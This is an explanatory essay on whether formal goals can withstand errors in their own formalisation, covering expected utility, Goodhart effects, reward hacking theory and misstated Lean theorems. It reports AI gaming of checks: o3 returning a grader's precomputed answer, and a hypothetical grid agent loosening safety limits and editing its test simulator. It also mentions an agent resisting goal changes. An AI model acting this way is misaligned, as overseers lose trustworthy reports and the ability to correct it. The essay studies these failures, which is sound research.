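# Can a formally specified goal be made robust to errors in its own formalisation?

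## Formal goals and the errors they can contain

A formal goal is an objective stated in mathematics or code, precisely enough for a machine to compute which of two results is better. The usual notation comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and most of the practical cases come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by collecting a numerical score. In both fields, before an agent (the person or program making the choices) can act on an objective, somebody has to write it down, and they may not write what they meant.

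The written goal, U, is the objective as stated in the mathematics or code. The intended goal, V, is what its designers wanted U to express. A formalisation error is any difference between U and V, or a mistake in the definitions that U relies on.

### Choosing by expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the standard framework with a person who is planning a long walk and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The acts are taking it and leaving it. The states, which the walker cannot control, are rain and no rain. The outcomes are what the walker ends up with: dry but encumbered, wet, or dry with free hands. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better, and the expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the act:

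$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Expected-utility maximisation means choosing the act with the highest probability-weighted total utility. The encyclopedia gives two versions of the example, both with a 0.6 chance of rain but with different utilities. We can call one set of utilities V and the other U, and treat the difference between them as a programmer's slight error in writing down the walker's preferences.

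| | Intended goal V | Written goal U |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, encumbered | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Dry, free hands | 10 | 8 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

Both columns rank the three outcomes in the same order. The walker should take the umbrella according to V, but an agent that maximises U leaves it at home, which is worse by 5 − 4 = 1 on the walker's own values.

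Most agents act more than once, so what they choose is a policy: a rule that fixes an action for every situation they may meet. Write V(π) for the expected intended value of a policy π, and π_U for the policy that scores highest on U. The loss is

$$L = \max_{\pi} V(\pi) - V(\pi_U)$$

A difference between U and V does not by itself cause a loss. Multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choices, so U = 2V + 3 is as good as V. Other errors matter only in some circumstances. If U agrees with V except that it scores getting wet at 1 instead of 0, the two goals give different advice only when the chance of rain is between 0.5 and about 0.56. When the chance is 0.6, the agent still takes the umbrella (5 against 4.6) and loses nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that research on specification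 errors can establish particular ways of failing but not, on its own, a probability of extinction.

In reinforcement learning, the written goal is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent maximises the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals fits this format. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which this is true, some of which are demanding. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode a goal on which two outcomes are incomparable, or on which no amount of one good makes up for another. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that preferences satisfying the usual axioms of rationality reduce to a sum of rewards only if they also meet an additivity condition. An author can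 therefore go wrong before choosing any rewards, by picking a format that cannot express V.

V may not exist. The essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates the claim that a utility function is a useful model of human preferences from the claim that a given person's values would converge on some utility function after enough reflection. People often conflate the two, and neither is obvious. A commenter on the essay describes a liking for chocolate that is steadier from moment to moment than their love for their children, though the love matters far more. Treating V as a definite function is an idealisation, justified because it makes "loss" calculable.

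### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is to leave out something the designer values. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) retells a thought experiment inspired by the film *Fantasia*, in which a robot gets reward 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and may flood the workplace to get it. The designer wanted a dry floor as well as a full cauldron, but the reward has no term for the floor, so the smallest gain in the probability of a full cauldron outweighs any amount of water damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves, for one formal model, that a robot optimising a single fixed proxy indefinitely reliably leaves the human worse off than at the start.

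Some omissions are milder. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a team at OpenAI used human ratings to train language models to summarise articles. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but none to penalise copying, so the models learned to copy whole sentences from the article. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges that the raters' preferences did not always match the company's own. Copying did keep the summaries accurate, however. On news articles, the team judged 29 of 30 summaries from the main copying model accurate, compared with 20 of 30 from a model that paraphrased more.

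A term in the goal can also pick out the wrong thing in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined a superintelligent AI whose goal relies on a classifier for smiling human faces. The classifier might classify a microscopic picture of a smiley face as smiling, and the easiest way to maximise smiles would then be to fill the galaxy with such pictures. Loosemore (2014) quotes this example in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* in order to attack it. Other goals about the real world raise the same difficulty. In *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, mlogan observes that it is easy to write a utility function about Go or a database, which are already formal objects, but hard to write one for "get me coffee".

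The term may also come to refer to nothing. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to hold a region of space at a given temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, U no longer assigns a value to any state. De Blanc proposes a map φ from each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one, so that the agent can use U to score new states. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four positions, aims for the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five positions. A computer search looked for the φ that let each model best simulate the other. The best result of ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the middle position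 almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The goal survived, since only the right-hand end scored 1. This was an easy case because the agent could see when it was at an end, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

Some researchers fear this breakdown and so want goals written entirely in mathematics. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, an essay from a small research organisation, argues that human concepts break as an AI learns and its picture of the world changes, whereas a fully formal expression does not depend on that picture. The expression must still connect to the world, and Orthogonal's proposal, QACI, does this through a distinctive piece of data causally linked to a person. The group thinks such data is easier to locate in physics than, say, diamonds. Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics in *formalizing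 the QACI alignment formal goal* and believe it has "most critical details filled in", but they do not call it complete.

A formal goal can also contain slips, where its writers know what they mean but write something else. The best-known real case comes from the same 2019 experiments. The model was trained to maximise r − β·KL, where r is a reward learned from human ratings, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures drift from the natural language of the original model, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that drift. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the net effect was to maximise −r − β·KL, which meant seeking low ratings while staying close to natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit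 text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested letting any rater halt training, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

Finally, U can be exactly right while another part of the formalisation is wrong. Suppose the walker's agent is given V itself, but its prior puts the chance of rain at 0.4 when the true chance is 0.6. It calculates an expected value of 6 for leaving the umbrella and 5 for taking it, so it leaves the umbrella and incurs the same loss of 1 as before.

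The term P_A(o) involves a subtler choice, because "the probability of an outcome given an act" has two readings, which can recommend opposite acts even when the utilities are the same. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box holding $1,000. A predictor who is 90% accurate has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both. Suppose utility is proportional to money and the two predictions are equally likely beforehand. If the agent treats its act as evidence about the prediction, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. If it counts only what the act causes, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the prediction was.

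Ties are a simpler problem. The rule allows any of several equally good acts. If the robot assigns probability 1 to the cauldron being full after either one bucket or a flood, both plans score 1, and an incidental feature of the code determines which one it carries out.

All these errors are in the goal and its definitions. A trained system may also fail to pursue the objective its developers trained it on. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, treat this as a separate problem because limited models, limited data and imperfect training cause it even when the objective is perfect. They also argue that nobody can in practice translate an aim as broad as satisfying human preferences into a perfect objective.

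### Understanding a goal and being moved by it

Even a very intelligent agent need not do what its authors meant if U contains a mistake. In the formula for expected utility, whatever the agent learns goes into the probabilities. If it learns that its authors meant V, it gets better at predicting what they will say and do, but U stays the same. The robot with the cauldron could predict exactly when its owner would get angry, but its reward would still have no term for that anger. *The formal goal is a pointer* starts from the same observation: a very capable AI will build a good model of human values whether or not it is aligned with them, and the purpose of the formal goal is to point at those values.

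Loosemore thinks this picture incoherent. He endorses the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's reply to the smiley-face story, which is that the story assumes an AI clever enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a face. He also argues that any intelligent system knows that its concepts are vague, its probabilities unreliable and its code the work of fallible engineers. When those engineers protest that a plan results from a design error, the system has every reason to believe them, and if it carried on regardless it would be treating its own conclusions as infallible. Loosemore adds that the scenarios presuppose one brittle architecture, with explicit goal statements at the centre. He expects real intelligence to spread its motivation over many weak constraints, so that no single bad definition determines its behaviour.

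The argument about fallibility works only if the agent treats U as a claim that can be mistaken. An ordinary maximiser uses U as the standard for ranking plans, and learning that the engineers meant something else does not change that standard. Designers can build an agent that treats the written goal as evidence of the intended one, or that checks its plans with them. Yudkowsky's answer, which Loosemore quotes, is that somebody has to write that part too, and can write it wrongly. For example, an agent told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so best by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore objects that an agent told to check first would have to ask before rewiring anyone. That is fair, but only if the duty to check is well written. His point about architecture, that U need not be a single formula at all, is stronger, but it doesn't help someone who wants to give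 an agent a formula.

Language models have strengthened the optimists' case. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* starts from the fact that GPT-4 followed human directions and kept within moral constraints fairly well, and examines whether specifying human values is easier than many safety researchers had believed. It argues that people can now consult a system that evaluates outcomes in a way they can understand, which once looked very hard to build. The essay explicitly does not claim that Yudkowsky's institute thought AIs would fail to *understand* human values.

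But such models can also act against the user's intention even when they can recognise it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote code that found the correct answer the grader had already computed and returned that. When asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Ignorance could explain similar failures in game-playing programs of the previous decade, which had no information about what their designers wanted, but it does not explain this one. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably judged its exploits to be what the user wanted, and METR allows that models may interpret such tests as games in which tricks are welcome. Understanding the user's intention is therefore not enough, but the essay's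 narrower claim survives, since a model that can judge outcomes well is a better starting point for U than a formula written by hand. "Maximise whatever the model approves" is still a written goal, though, and can differ from V like any other.

### What it would mean to be robust

Since no author can guarantee that U = V, it is useful to ask what a design achieves when they differ. The answer depends on the class of errors considered, and we can hold the design to three standards.

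The most ambitious form of robustness is recovering V, which means that despite the error, the agent ends up with a policy that is best by the intended goal, or approaches one as it learns. If U is just V multiplied by a positive constant, maximising U is enough, because the same policies are best under both. For most other errors, the agent needs some source of information besides U, because many different intentions could have led to the same faulty formula.

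A design can instead bound the loss, which is what "robust" means when used without a qualifier. For example, if U is within ε of V on every outcome, and nothing else is wrong, the loss is at most 2ε: the best policy by V scores at most ε lower on U than on V, the agent's policy scores at least as well on U as that policy does, and the agent's policy scores at most ε lower on V than on U. In the umbrella table, the largest discrepancy is 2, so the loss is guaranteed to be at most 4, and the actual loss was 1. The condition is hard to meet, because U must be close to V on every outcome, and a reward that ignores the floor is far from V when the building is flooded.

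An agent fails safely if the result is not much worse than some tolerable reference point, such as the agent doing nothing. It can fail safely and still have a large loss if the best available policy would have been very good. A commenter on Orthogonal's essay similarly says that designs should degrade gracefully, so that avoiding catastrophe does not depend on solving the hardest problem first. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for building systems that follow instructions in safe ways, because this leaves far more "error tolerance" than giving an AI a long-term goal that it optimises extremely hard. The incoherent text that a flipped reward usually produces would have been a safer failure than the fluent, maximally bad output of OpenAI's 2019 bug.

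## Why small errors in a goal can cause large losses

If U and V differ by at most ε on every outcome the agent could bring about, the loss is at most 2ε, so a small error causes only a small loss. This bound holds however many policies there are and however well the agent searches them. No smaller bound is possible, because if U is ε too high for one policy and ε too low for another, the agent can prefer the first even when it is almost 2ε worse according to V.

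The guarantee is useful only if ε is small compared with what the agent could achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where it isn't. One state, the terminal goal, gives a large reward M, but an agent that goes there must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An intermediate state matters only as a way to reach the goal. The written reward is correct except that it gives M/20 in this intermediate state. By staying there, the agent collects M/20 at every step, which is more than it would average by going for the goal, so it stays forever. The loss per step is below the bound of 2ε = M/10, but the best policy averages less than M/20 per step, so the agent can lose all the reward it could have gained without exceeding the bound.

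The other weak point is the phrase "every outcome the agent could bring about". Designers compare U with their intentions on outcomes they have seen or imagined, which are mostly ordinary. A maximiser instead looks for the outcomes where U is highest, and U can be high either because V is high or because the error is high.

### Choosing the best of a million

Suppose an agent has a million options and picks the one with the highest U, where U = V + X and X is the error. For each option, V and X are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The highest U will be about 6.9. Since V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen option has a V of about 3.4. The option with the highest V would have had about 4.9. The agent gets only half the value that U indicated, but that is still far above the average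 of 0.

The error could instead come from a heavy-tailed distribution, with V unchanged. Extreme values are still rare in such a distribution, but much more common than under the bell curve. One example is a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its variance is also 1. Far from the centre, the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³. The largest of a million such errors is typically around 67, and it almost always determines which option wins.

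| Error X (variance 1 in both cases) | Typical highest U | Average V of the chosen option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 67 | 0.06 | 4.8 |

In both cases the correlation between U and V across all options is 0.71, so a designer who checked only that number would find the two written goals equally good. But the second agent picks an option barely better than a random one.

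A very high U can come from a fairly high V plus a fairly large error, or from one enormous value. If V and the error are both normally distributed, the first is more likely, so a very high U is a sign of a high V. If the error is heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is the more likely explanation, and it carries no information about V. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove results for both kinds of error, for an agent that picks at random among options whose U is above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected V falls back to its ordinary average if the error is heavy-tailed and V's own tail is sufficiently lighter. The expected V grows without bound if the error has a very light tail and is independent of V, and V has no upper limit.

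Large losses from small errors in a formalised goal are a mathematical version of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They study the correlation between the measure and the intended goal among only the top-scoring options. Suppose the error has a tenth of the goal's standard deviation, which makes the overall correlation about 0.995. If the errors are normally distributed, there is no cause for worry by their formula until the agent picks something like the top 2 in 10²² options. If the errors follow a power law, their rule of thumb is to select no more narrowly than the top 10%. Under that rule, selecting the top 1% safely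 requires a correlation of at least 0.99995, and selecting one option in a million requires a correlation within about half a trillionth of 1.

Light tails do not help if the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Neither distribution has a heavy tail, but expected V goes to zero as the threshold on U rises, because only options with V between −1 and 1 have errors that could raise U that high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every value of V but its tail is thickest where V is very low. Selection then drives V to minus infinity.

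To find out which kind of error real written goals have, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, neural networks trained to predict human ratings of text. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 passages from a language model with one of them. Most of the scores looked normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. This is evidence that the errors are light-tailed, but earlier experiments had found that optimising such models too hard makes the text worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict where optimisation will become harmful, because without a mathematical description of the error, a harmless gap looks the same as a ruinous one. That may be too strong, since measuring tails is a start on such a description. But the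 measurements have to cover the region the agent will search, which random sampling rarely reaches.

### Leaving something out

Errors of omission cause trouble even without randomness. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world by L attributes, all of which the human values. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum. The written goal rises with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.

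"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. The designer's true goal, V, is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The system's goal, U, is the sum of only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. No quantity can fall below zero, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts at 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement and 6 for each of the others, so V is 18. Moving all four to 5 would raise V to its maximum of 20. But U can still rise beyond that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. V is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

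The first theorem generalises the outcome of this example. If optimisation converges, every attribute missing from U is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that U includes, and score higher.

The minimum might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it is not. Suppose that, for any level u, the feasible states with V at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Then for every incomplete U and every u, however low, optimising U pushes V to u or below if some missing attribute has a low enough minimum. The proof takes the state with the highest U among those with V at least u and shows that the same small trade raises U further, so the agent's final state must lie outside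 that set. The theorem also shows that the guarantee fails without compactness. Diminishing returns to each attribute are one way to meet the condition.

The proviso about minimums matters, as an example in the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. A world has two features, happiness x and beauty y, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20 and neither feature can go below zero. V is x + y, but the agent maximises U, which is x alone, so it finishes with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. V falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that optimisation makes things worse than they were. Neth also finds the condition too demanding, because it excludes every V that has a lower limit. If V is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better, compactness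 fails, but the agent ends up in the same state.

Both objections seem right, and they narrow the result. Optimising an incomplete U reliably removes whatever U omits. Whether the loss is small or catastrophic depends on how bad the world can get along the missing dimension. That depends on V and the world, so the designer would have to know it separately.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A designer might ask for a simplified U such that raising U never lowers V. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. If U and V are unhackable, an agent can stop at any point on the way to maximising U without having lowered V.

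They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The reward for a plan is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| Intended reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom beat the kitchen alone |

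In this example, the goal can leave out one room without harm, but not two. Treating the rooms as equal does harm only if the kitchen matters more than the other two combined.

Even the harmless cases can become harmful if the robot may act at random. In the first row, a policy that cleans only the attic is worth 1 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9 is worth 0.9 by U and 1.9 by V, so U ranks it below the first policy and V ranks it above. The paper's first theorem shows that if the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one is indifferent between all policies. This is because mixing policies in different proportions gives a continuous range of values, so any difference in how U and V weigh outcomes leads them to rank some pair of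 policies in opposite orders. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by U, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

If the list of policies is finite, though, every V has a U that is unhackable, not indifferent and not equivalent to V. The proof gradually changes V into a reward that reverses one of V's rankings. Before the changing reward reverses any ranking, it must tie two policies that V ranks differently, and the reward at that point serves as U.

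This standard is strict, "arguably too strict" in the paper's words. U fails it if some elaborate policy scores low on U and high on V, even if an agent that maximises U would never find that policy. The standard also differs from a limit on the loss. A U that stays within ε of V everywhere will usually be hackable, because it misorders some policies that V scores almost equally, but the resulting loss in V is never more than 2ε. So the theorem rules out simplified goals for which raising U never lowers V, but it does not rule out robust goals.

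*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker requirement. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking occurs when the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is close to the failure a designer fears, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its repair method produces are not hackable in this sense. However, the proof only guarantees that optimising the repaired reward does no worse than the base policy, so the guarantee is weak if the base policy is poor.

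### How much a goal must convey

Perhaps a more careful designer could avoid the errors described so far. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about V a written goal must contain before it is safe to give to a very capable agent.

In the model, the designer's goal, V, is a random function that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The environment, also random, fixes how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The designer writes the agent's goal, U, knowing V but not the environment. The agent then learns the environment exactly and follows the policy with the highest expected U. Both goals are "consequentialist", meaning they score outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

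The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best performance a policy can achieve when chosen without information about the environment or V. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which leaves the world about as valuable to the designer as before. The second is the performance of an agent that knows the environment but optimises a goal unrelated to V. The paper expects this to be far worse, because a competent agent rearranges the world to suit its goal. Let b be the average value in this second case plus half its standard deviation. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold τ, which lies between b and the first baseline.

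The last ingredient is attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, and average that over environments. Let p be the largest such figure for any outcome. The first theorem states that if the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, if V is independent of what is attainable, and if the agent's expected performance is at least τ, then

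$$I(V;U) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D(\tau \,\|\, b), \qquad D(\tau \,\|\, b) = \tau \log_2\frac{\tau}{b} + (1-\tau)\log_2\frac{1-\tau}{1-b}$$

Here I(V;U) is the mutual information between the two goals, in bits. A designer who specifies U with a fixed-length message needs at least that many bits.

D measures roughly how much it takes to pick out one good outcome when most are bad. The factor 1/p is there because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the outcome U ranks highest turns out to be impossible, the agent moves down the list, so U has to have good outcomes in about the first 1/p places.

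The paper illustrates the count with a toy version that sorts all outcomes at random into 1/p groups. After the designer has finished, a random draw decides which group is attainable, and the agent takes the outcome in that group with the highest U. For the result to be good on average, the top outcome in nearly every group has to be good. The groups are independent, so information in U about one group doesn't help with the others, and the total is at least 1/p times D. The general proof is similar. Averaged over environments, no outcome can occur with probability above p, so the agent can do no better on average than the 1/p outcomes with the highest U.

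The second theorem lets the agent generalise. It assumes that the outcomes are divided into cells that the agent already knows, and that V is constant within each cell and independent between cells. The same bound then holds, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, which is the chance that a capable agent could reach an outcome in that cell.

If p is one in a million, τ is 0.5 and b is 0.01, then D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives about 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is a small file but too long to write comfortably by hand.

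The bound becomes prohibitive only when p is much smaller. When p is one in a trillion, the bound is 291 gigabytes, and when p is one in 10¹⁸, it is 291 petabytes. A reward model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and cannot contain more information than that about anything. Lowering b has much less effect, because b enters the bound through a logarithm. If optimising an unrelated goal turned out perfectly once in a billion attempts and was worth nothing otherwise, b would be about 0.000016, and D would still be only about 7 bits.

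Marklund and colleagues argue that the real figures are enormous. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, they suggest, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. The second claim is easy to accept for single outcomes, since no agent can make the entire future come out exactly one way. The first claim requires D itself to run to terabytes, and with τ at 0.5, b would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Assuming so small a b is far stronger than assuming that optimising the wrong goal is nearly always disastrous.

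Independence between outcomes carries most of the weight. Under the first theorem's assumption, two logs that differ by one character have unrelated values, so U has to deal with each separately. Nobody's values are like that. The second theorem is the one that matters in practice, and there everything depends on the size of the cells. If one cell were "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", a capable agent could reach it in most environments. Then p would be close to 1, and the bound would be a couple of bits. (That would not make a safe U easy to write. It would only mean that the theorem no longer shows it to be hard.)

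The paper's answer is that similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. In a deterministic environment, if every outcome in a cell is attainable whenever any of them is, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. That condition may roughly hold for narrow cells, but it seems false for broad ones, because when one way of keeping the power on is blocked, others usually stay open. So the theorems support the conditional claim that a safe U is out of reach if what people value cannot be captured by a manageable number of broad categories that agents can reliably reach. They do not settle whether it can be, which is the old dispute about how complex human values are.

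The agent in the model is also ideal, in that it knows the environment and finds the exact maximum of U. The bound does not apply to weaker agents, and a third theorem in the paper shows that some limited amount of optimisation can beat the harmless baseline even when U conveys very little.

Finally, the designer specifies U once and never changes it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly not the best approach, and that an agent could ask questions or accept feedback as it goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one such interaction, in which the human issues a new incomplete goal at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the intervals, V rises at every step until the attributes the human could name no longer matter more than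 the rest. The human doesn't have to plan for every contingency in advance, because they can see which one has arisen. But if the robot may waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the human's safest move is to switch it off immediately. The human must also remain able to change the goal, which the model assumes.

### Patching one failure at a time

Most engineers would change the goal as problems appear, and this often works. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can typically rule out any particular failure after identifying it. They imagine an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

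Suppose the designer adds a large penalty for changing the limits. This rules out one plan, but U still counts protective shutdowns as failures, so the next-best plan will probably exploit the same mistake. The agent might smooth the sensor readings so that they rarely reach the limits, or delay the signal that triggers a shutdown. If the designer forbids those as well, the agent might classify shutdowns as maintenance. AI safety researchers call this the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, in which the agent responds to each patch by moving to the permitted plan most like the forbidden one.

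The heavy-tailed example shows how slow patching can be. Suppose the designer notices that the top option is bad and bans it, then keeps banning each new top option. After a thousand bans, the top remaining option still scores about 6 on U, but its expected V is only about 0.7, when an option worth 4.9 is available. This assumes that errors are scattered at random. When similar plans share the same error, as they do in the grid, banning one plan leaves many others with that error still available.

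A patch can also make a goal look fixed when it isn't. The agent may behave well only because the best plan it can currently think of happens to be harmless. A more capable version will consider more plans, including some harmful ones that no patch blocks. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that no more patches are needed, and if the agent has become able to resist changes to its goal by then, the designer may be unable to add another.

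Patching fails when the space of plans is too large to survey and U only approximates V. In noughts and crosses, a designer can list every move and check that a ban covers what it should. Nobody can list every position in chess, but the rules define winning exactly, so U contains no error for a program to exploit. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has taken the failure of patching as a reason not to build agents that maximise an explicit formula with ad hoc penalties, since that design also looks hopeless on other grounds. Another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, would have the agent treat the patches as information about the errors that remain.

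A broader ban, such as one on anything the grid's operators would object to, rules out far more plans than a list does, but it is still part of U and can be written wrongly. If it allows even a few bad plans that score highly on the rest of U, a maximiser will choose one of them.

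## Checking a formalisation before it is used

A written goal is easiest to correct before any agent has it. How much checking helps at that stage depends on how often careful people get a formal statement wrong and how many of their mistakes checking would find. Nobody has written enough formal goals about the real world to measure how common errors are in them. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where people have written many thousands of statements in a form that computers can read and have tried hard to prove them, both on their own and with programs.

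### What a proof checker certifies

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which a user writes a theorem and its proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of the proof against logical axioms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the problem somebody had in mind. The formal statement therefore corresponds to U, and the mathematician's intention to V. If a mistake makes the statement easy to prove, a program searching for proofs will probably find the easy proof.

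The kernel can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that let a bogus proof pass as checked. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The same article describes the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 17 million lines of Lean. No human could check that proof line by line, but people can read the statement and the definitions it uses, so human effort is most useful there.

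A question by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 728 on a website that collects his problems, shows what can go wrong. The website's version asked whether, for all positive numbers ε and C, there are positive whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that

$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,(a+b-n)! \qquad\text{and}\qquad a+b > n + C\log n$$

where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. Volunteers translated this accurately into Lean for *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection based at Google DeepMind. But nothing in the statement stops us from choosing n = 1. Then log n is zero and C no longer matters. Take any whole number k larger than ε, and let a = k and b = k + 1. The second condition becomes 2k + 1 > 1. The first requires k!(k+1)! to divide (2k)!, which it always does, because the quotient is a Catalan number, the number of ways to arrange k pairs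 of brackets correctly. If k is 3, for example, the quotient is 720/144 = 5.

That proves the formal statement for every ε and C but doesn't answer the question that interested Erdős. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing the collection, classes this as a mistake in the source, which had left out an upper limit on a + b and the requirement that ε be small. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for any C′ larger than C. When n is 1, a + b would have to be both more than 1 and less than 1, so the proof no longer works.

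### How often the statements are wrong

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 competition problems in miniF2F, which researchers had used for years to test theorem-proving programs. In more than half of them, the formal statement differed from the one in ordinary language. The team corrected over 300 Lean statements and found 16 problems that were unprovable as written. Many of the other mismatches made the problem easier, for example because the formaliser had dropped part of the question or added a helpful assumption.

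*Formal Conjectures* has stricter procedures. A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Even so, its maintainers have fixed 291 misstatements in a collection that now holds 7,559 statements.

| Kind of mistake | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source | 140 | Leaving out a condition that the source states |
| Misunderstanding Lean's types or operations | 103 | Requiring a polynomial's coefficients to be odd "for all i", including the zeros above its degree |
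| Missing an unstated convention | 23 | Writing "for every N" where the source means every large N |
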